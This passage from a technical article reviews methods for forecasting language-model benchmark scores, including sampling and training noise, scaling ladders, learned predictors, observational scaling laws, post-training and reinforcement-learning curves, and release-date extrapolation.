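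A possible remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute. This is probably because larger models learn what kind of answer a question calls for, which makes all the plausible options more probable. One could therefore fit a separate trend to each wrong option of each question. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether such trends could be extrapolated. When Bhagia and colleagues used a single combined measure that included the wrong options, their MMLU forecasts got much worse.

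### How much chance moves a score

HumanEval and GSM8K have no wrong options to compare, but their scores can be noisy. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

for a test of n problems on which the model's true score is p. With 164 problems and a true score of 50%, this is √(0.25/164) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. About one time in twenty, the measured score will be more than 7.7 points too high or too low. For GPT-4's 67.0%, the standard error is 3.7 points. On a test of 1,000 problems it would be 1.5.

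The formula treats the problems as a random sample from a much larger collection, so it describes how well the score would carry over to new problems of the same kind. A forecaster usually wants the score on the same 164 problems, where chance matters less. Problems that the model always or never solves add no randomness. If the test were an even mix of problems with the three Codex pass rates given earlier (0.9, 0.17 and 0.005), the average score would be 36%. With one sample per problem, the standard error would be 2.2 points instead of the formula's 3.7, and with 20 samples per problem it would fall to 0.5.

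Even a standard error of 2.2 points is large for a developer comparing two training recipes, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points. A 3-point lead from one sample per problem is therefore very little evidence that one recipe is better.

### Noise from the training run

Extra samples cannot remove the randomness in training. To measure it, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each. Ten differed only in the random seed for their starting parameters, and the other ten only in the order of their training data. Scores also varied between checkpoints of the same run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, ARC-Challenge accuracy spanned 1.7 points.

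Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds or data orders also varied more between late checkpoints (R² = 0.82 for seeds and 0.86 for data order). Developers can therefore estimate this noise by testing the last few checkpoints of one run, without training extra copies of the model.

Heineman and colleagues then compared noise with forecast errors, using Bhagia and colleagues' ladder and two-step method to predict OLMo 2 13B's scores on 30 tasks. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where the 13B model's score fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.65, so noise accounts for less than half of the variation in errors (R² = 0.43). They also point out that a forecast is partly lucky if its error is smaller than the fluctuation in the final score.

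To compare datasets, developers need the differences between models to be larger than the noise. Heineman and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models, and the noise is the typical fluctuation between checkpoints, each divided by the average score. The table gives this ratio for 1-billion-parameter models trained on the 25 DataDecide datasets, and the relative error of the forecasts for OLMo 2 13B. Both are shown for the ordinary score and for bits per byte on the correct answer.

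| Test | Signal-to-noise, score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Forecast error, score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |

On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst of the 25 DataDecide datasets was only slightly larger than the variation in a single model's score between checkpoints. This helps explain why small models' GSM8K scores were no use for ranking the datasets. The forecast of the 13B model's GSM8K score was off by more than a third. HumanEval did better on both counts.

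The much lower errors in the bits-per-byte column are for predicting bits per byte itself. A developer who wants a GSM8K score must still convert the bits-per-byte forecast, which is the harder step, and the 38.6% error includes that conversion.

Some remedies for noise need little extra compute. Averaging the small models' results over their last checkpoints improved the bits-per-byte forecasts on 20 of the 30 tasks. It roughly halved the error on GSM8K but slightly increased it on HumanEval.

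Removing poor questions can also help. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full test. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Even a test with many questions can be noisy. BoolQ has enough questions to keep sampling error small, but its scores vary a lot between checkpoints.

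Averaging over tasks did not make forecasts accurate for mathematics and code, though it had worked well for Gadre and colleagues. The forecast of the average score was off by 46% on six mathematics tests and by 30% on four code tests. If the small models in the ladder are too weak for all the tests, the forecasts may all miss in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel the errors.

### Badly tuned small models

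Small models can also look worse than they should when their settings are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size did not give them a usable curve. Trying 64 gave a visible but imprecise curve, and trying 256 gave an accurate one.

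Tuning gets easier as models grow. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who makes the same modest effort at every size will therefore tune the smallest models worst. Their losses will be too high, the improvement with size will look too steep, and the forecast for the large model will probably be too optimistic.

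This study is about loss, but any error in the loss curve carries over into a two-step forecast. Its findings may also explain part of the disorder in the 46 tasks, because Gadre and colleagues searched through 435 small models for good settings at 20 tokens per parameter, then reused those settings at every other ratio, from 5 to 640.

Long extrapolations remain risky even with careful tuning. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the curve to several separate samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but gave very different values for the loss floor. Forecasts depend more on that floor the further they extend.

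### Dependence on the training data

A benchmark can be predictable for models trained on one dataset but not for those trained on another. Code and mathematics scores, for example, were unpredictable for the models Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4. Loss predicts scores better when the training data is fixed. Lourie and colleagues (2026) assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, regardless of size or architecture. They tested this for two variants of the usual design on several easy tasks, including ARC-Easy, and the results fell on one curve.

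*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* finds that benchmark results mostly follow loss, but some differences between architectures remain. Models that reuse their layers or grow during training scored higher than expected from their loss on several reading tests and on Dyck Languages, a test of matching brackets. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with nearly equal loss had substantially different benchmark scores.

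### A learned predictor

If no single equation fits every task, a forecaster can train a neural network to recognize the different kinds of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a study from New York University, does this with NeuNeu, a small network of 19.5 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 144 DataDecide runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 curves.

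To make a prediction, NeuNeu needs three things from the model whose future score it predicts:

- the model's accuracy on the task at earlier checkpoints
- the amount of training between those checkpoints, and between the last one and the point to predict
- the probabilities the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text

From these it produces a range of likely scores with a middle estimate.

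In the tests, NeuNeu used the first 20% of a training run to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its average error on the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average loss into accuracy. The test runs included a new seed, a dataset absent from NeuNeu's training, Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that departs from the standard pure-transformer design. On 13 tasks excluded from its training data, NeuNeu was still more accurate than logistic curves fitted to those tasks.

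An ordinary forecast is made before the run begins, when the large model has no checkpoints, so a developer can't supply the early accuracies and token probabilities that NeuNeu needs. By the time NeuNeu can make this kind of prediction, the developer has already used a fifth of the training compute, and the remaining extrapolation is at most fivefold. For the largest Delphi model, the first 20% would have taken about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, far more than an entire typical small ladder.

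Most of the network's advantage over logistic curves came from the earlier accuracies. A version that saw only those achieved about 90% of the improvement, and the token probabilities added the other 10%. The logistic curves had no access to the early scores, but they used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Early scores were not enough by themselves. An older network that extrapolates learning curves of all kinds did about as well as the logistic curves, so training on language models' curves clearly helped.

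NeuNeu's error varies widely between tasks. On HellaSwag, its average error was 0.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the logistic curve. On BoolQ, it was 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 points from always guessing the average BoolQ score in the training data. BoolQ scores are noisy from one checkpoint to the next, which may prevent any predictor from doing much better.

NeuNeu is best suited to deciding whether to continue a run. Given the first fifth of two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for logistic curves. Its ranges were meant to contain 80% of the true scores and contained 77.6%. All 66 tasks are classification tasks, so it is unknown whether the method would work on tasks that require writing programs or solutions to mathematics problems.

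## Forecasts across model families and after further training

A forecaster who can't train a model ladder can still use the scores that developers publish. Hundreds of open models have results on the same benchmarks, and some are far larger than anything a university could train. But they differ in data, design and post-training, so the forecaster needs a common scale to compare them. Delphi used other developers' models only to convert bits per byte into scores, while other forecasts rely on such models entirely.

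### Training compute as the common scale

The simplest scale is training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests it in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) on 36 models from 11 architectures, whose compute spans five orders of magnitude. Some models divide their compute badly between parameters and training tokens, so Epoch AI estimates each model's loss from its size and amount of data, then calculates how much compute a well-balanced model would need to reach that loss. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a better-balanced model could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute.

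Epoch AI then fitted an S-curve relating this adjusted compute to the score. It did this for MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from the larger BIG-Bench benchmark. To test the forecasts, it held out the models with the most compute. Forecasts of the overall scores across a tenfold compute gap were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and the errors grew with the gap. The method needed some models that already scored well above chance.

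Scores on single BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict than the average. More than half of the tasks had prediction errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. Gadre and colleagues also found single tests harder to predict than averages within their own models, so mixing model families is not the only cause.

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, an outside forecaster used a similar method to predict its MMLU score. The forecaster guessed that GPT-4 would have 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, for which Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.87. The forecaster then fitted a straight line to the losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models, including GPT-3, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, and predicted a score of about 79%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

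In a review after GPT-4's release, the forecaster calculated the error as about 8% of the true score and called the prediction fairly accurate. A critic replied that the forecast implied GPT-4 would get about 21% of the questions wrong, roughly 50% more than the 13.6% it actually missed. Both calculations are correct, but the critic's is more informative near the top of the scale, where a difference of a few points can mean a much better model.

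Most of the error seems to have come from underestimating GPT-4's training compute. Later estimates put it at about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the forecaster's figure. With that amount, split optimally between model size and training data, the same formula and line give about 88%. The line could not have worked for much longer, because it reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77, and the formula allows losses as low as 1.69.

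This is a registered forecast because anyone could read it before the result existed. It gives a single number for a multiple-choice test, and the forecaster did not predict GPT-4's score on HumanEval or GSM8K.

### Ability scores in place of compute

Training compute predicts code scores poorly across model families. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model, and StarCoder2-15B, a much smaller model trained mainly on code, each used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in training, but BLOOM scored 12% on HumanEval and StarCoder2-15B scored 46%. Both are base models, so the difference comes from pretraining.

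In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed comparing models by what they can do instead. The method has four steps:

1. Make a table of scores. Theirs had 77 base models from 21 families as rows and eight common benchmarks as columns, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Reduce the columns to a few ability scores with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combinations of columns that best account for the differences between rows.
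3. Relate the ability scores to training compute within each family.
4. Fit an S-curve that predicts a harder task from the ability scores.

Three ability scores accounted for about 97% of the variation in the table. The first accounted for nearly 80% and is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, with GSM8K and MMLU counting most. The second contrasts mathematics and code with common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. The third depends mostly on HumanEval.

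Within a family, an ability score S rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ · log₁₀(C) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. Ten times more compute raises the first ability score by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.17 in Pythia. The last step uses one set of constants for everyone:

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here σ is the standard S-curve, and the forecaster estimates the β values and α from the weaker models. The forecaster assumes that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but that models with the same abilities get the same score on the harder task, whoever trained them.

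To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues express each model's abilities as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On GSM8K, their fitted curves give a model equivalent to Llama 2 7B a score of about 6% when the prompt contains only solved examples and 17% when it also leads the model to reason step by step. For a model equivalent to Llama 2 70B, the scores are 17% and 61%. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning grows from about 10 percentage points to more than 40, and the researchers could estimate this growth from the weaker models alone.

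For the GSM8K backtest, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 models trained with more. They left GSM8K out of the ability scores because the input would otherwise have included the results they were predicting. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, which are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors. MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in MATH. AgentBench and AgentBoard test models on tasks that take many actions.

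| Test | Error using ability scores | Error using training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, solved examples only | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning | 6.9 | 19 |
| MATH level 5 | 4.7 | 11 |
| AgentBench (GPT-4 and Claude 2 held out) | 1.5 | unknown compute |
| AgentBoard (GPT-4 held out) | 6.0 | unknown compute |

The last two rows show the forecasts from outside OpenAI that most resemble its forecast of GPT-4. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of the models on each agent benchmark and predicted their results from models that scored at least 10 points lower. HumanEval had the largest weight of any benchmark in both forecasts, so skill at short programming problems was a good predictor of which models would make good agents.

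These small errors are weak evidence, though, because only one or two models were held out. The errors also depend on how many ability scores the forecaster uses. On AgentBoard, the error was 14 points with one score, 3.6 with two, 6.0 with three and 13 with four. The team chose three partly because it worked best across most of its experiments, which someone making a real forecast would not have known.

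To guard against hindsight, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In the updated results, their curves were typically off by about 8 points on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 21 for curves based on compute.

A developer still can't use the method directly before a training run. To predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's actual scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the other simple tests. The developer would first have to extrapolate the new model's ability scores from smaller models in the same family, and the study's main tests don't include that step. HumanEval was only an input, so the study doesn't forecast HumanEval scores.

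### Why post-training makes forecasting harder

The methods above mostly ignore post-training. Ruan and colleagues restricted their GSM8K and MATH analyses to base models for this reason, and where they list compute for post-trained models, they count only pretraining. But almost all the models people use have had further training, which can change code and mathematics scores a great deal while adding little to total compute.

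In their data, for example, five post-trained models built on Llama 2 13B, all with the same 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining, scored between 18% and 39% on HumanEval. The base model scored 18%. Meta's chat version scored no higher, while another group's version, WizardLM, scored more than twice as high. A curve based on pretraining compute would predict the same score for all of these models.

The gap can be even wider when pretraining differs too. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 32% on HumanEval and DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat scored 70%, although their pretraining compute was within 5% of each other.

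Forecasting within one family avoids part of the problem if the developer post-trains every size in the same way. Van Adrichem and colleagues relied on this consistency when they applied hints to post-trained Qwen and Gemma models. Across families, a forecaster also has to predict how the target model will be post-trained.

### The best score attainable at a given compute

One way to handle the variety of training recipes is to forecast the scores that the best of them achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models, including about 2,400 that they tested themselves. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed.

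The boundary is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, fitted with a penalty that makes it follow the top of the data instead of the middle. The penalty for a score above the curve is 49 times the penalty for a score equally far below it (0.98/0.02 = 49), so the fitted curve has few models above it. Using a percentile instead of the single best score keeps one unusually high score from setting the boundary.

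For a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 54% on MATH level 5, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. None of the six benchmarks tests programming.

To see whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the models of one period and checked it on those of the next. Most periods were three months long, and the last ended in March 2025. The boundary barely moved on MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories), where between 0% and 4% of the new models scored above it, close to the intended 2%. On MATH level 5, too many new models scored above it, and IFEval showed a weaker drift in the same direction. Models released up to March 2026 again exceeded the old boundary mainly in mathematics.

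This stability is less impressive than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues checked each boundary only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they were forecasting later models, not larger ones. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the predicted share of models below the boundary was off by 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve and only 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The boundary is also a target that a developer with an ordinary recipe should expect to fall short of.

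The result for mathematics matters more for forecasts of reasoning scores. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable MATH level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases may come from developers training small models on more text, which raises their compute without changing their size. Still, a forecast that extended the early mathematics results would have been far too low.

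Contamination could also raise mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for it by comparing 90 models' scores on the 2025 AIME with their scores on MATH-500. Models released after the AIME problems became public did slightly better on them than expected from their MATH-500 scores, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH level 5 and IFEval. On a test of knowledge, a forecast for a base model may therefore apply fairly well to the post-trained model. On mathematics, the developer also has to forecast the gain from post-training.

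### Extending a reinforcement-learning run

Much of that gain now comes from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1.

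Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the pass rate, C is now the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL begins. A is the ceiling that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

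In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the curve closely. They did the same for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. A run that trained on mathematics and code together also followed its two extrapolated curves. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 2 percentage points, so a difference of that size between recipes may be noise.

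These are short extrapolations, with compute gaps of 2 to 3, and each fit uses early results from the run it predicts. A developer can use them to decide whether to continue a run, as with NeuNeu, but not to forecast it before it starts. The predicted score is the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, which Khatri and colleagues chose because they considered public benchmarks less suitable for studying predictability. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while this pass rate kept rising, so an RL curve that predicts the pass rate accurately can still forecast AIME scores poorly.

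The ceiling is the most valuable part of such a forecast and the hardest to estimate early, because runs with different ceilings can have almost the same early scores. Suppose a model starts at 20% and B is 1. With a ceiling of 60% and C_mid at 5,000 GPU-hours, it scores 31% after 2,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 50,000. With a ceiling of 80% and C_mid at 7,500, it scores 33% and 72% at the same points.

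Small changes to the training recipe can change the ceiling. In one comparison, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better with little compute end up worse with more.

### From small models to large ones after RL

Forecasting a large model's score after RL from small models' scores after RL would require scaling laws that cover both pretraining and RL, which Khatri and colleagues left to future work. Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute, so the small model's curve could not simply be used as a forecast for the large one.

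Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the connection between pretraining and post-training in chess, where training takes little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles, starting from 36 combinations of model and pretraining.

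Because the ceiling was impossible to identify from their shorter runs, Shen and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute:

R(C) = R_ref + slope · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen reference amount of compute, C_ref. If the slope is 5 points, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points, until the curve begins to level off. Pretraining loss was a good predictor of the score at a given amount of RL compute, and the slope rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Models with more pretraining therefore started RL from a higher score and improved faster.

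If the same held for language models, a developer could forecast the pretraining loss from a ladder and then use that loss to forecast the score after RL. There is little evidence outside chess. Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and started RL from checkpoints at 10 to 200 billion tokens. Longer pretraining again gave higher scores and faster improvement, but they tested only one model size, so the experiment can't show whether the relationship extends to larger models.

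RL also changes scores on tests it does not target. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not raise its scores on every other test.

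Cheng and colleagues found that RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, because the model concentrated on fewer ways of solving each problem. On a planning task called BoxNet, where success was rare before RL, Qwen improved on both, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. A base model's pass rate over many attempts therefore doesn't reliably predict its pass rate in one attempt after RL.

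Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to the early part of their RL runs and compared them with later results. The curves' accuracy depended on the mixture of training problems and the kind of test, so the orderly curves that Khatri and colleagues found for held-back problems may not appear on other benchmarks.

### Forecasting agents from release dates

Outsiders usually don't know how much pretraining or RL compute went into the leading commercial models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates instead. They fitted a straight line relating the best models' release dates to their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then used an S-curve to convert the Elo rating into a benchmark score.

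This approach assumes that compute, algorithms and post-training will together keep improving at their recent pace. In backtests on 38 models and six benchmarks, the typical error for the best models was 9.5 points using Elo, 8.2 using the first ability score instead, and 11.9 when predicting scores directly from compute. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because it was available for nearly all the leading models. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, so the backtests provide little evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

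In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing real problems in open-source software, Cybench on hacking exercises, and RE-Bench on machine learning research engineering, where a score of 1 matches the human expert baseline. An agent's score depends on both the model and the tools and instructions around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple setup and 62% with the best public one, so they made separate forecasts for the two kinds of setup.

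| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, scored 80.9%. This was between the two forecasts, about 6 points below the one for the best setups. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, if anything, because they had not allowed for models that reason at length before answering. The 54% forecast is harder to judge, since a fair test would run their simple agent on the newer models.

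A miss of 6 points over eleven months is good for a method that uses only dates and public votes, and it is smaller than the typical error in the backtests. But the forecast's intervals were wide. For the best setups, the team expected a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For an RE-Bench score of 1, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

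By then, the contamination that led OpenAI to drop the test had also made the score a less reliable measure of ability. Pimpale and colleagues' curve could not show whether higher scores came from contamination or from real progress in software engineering.
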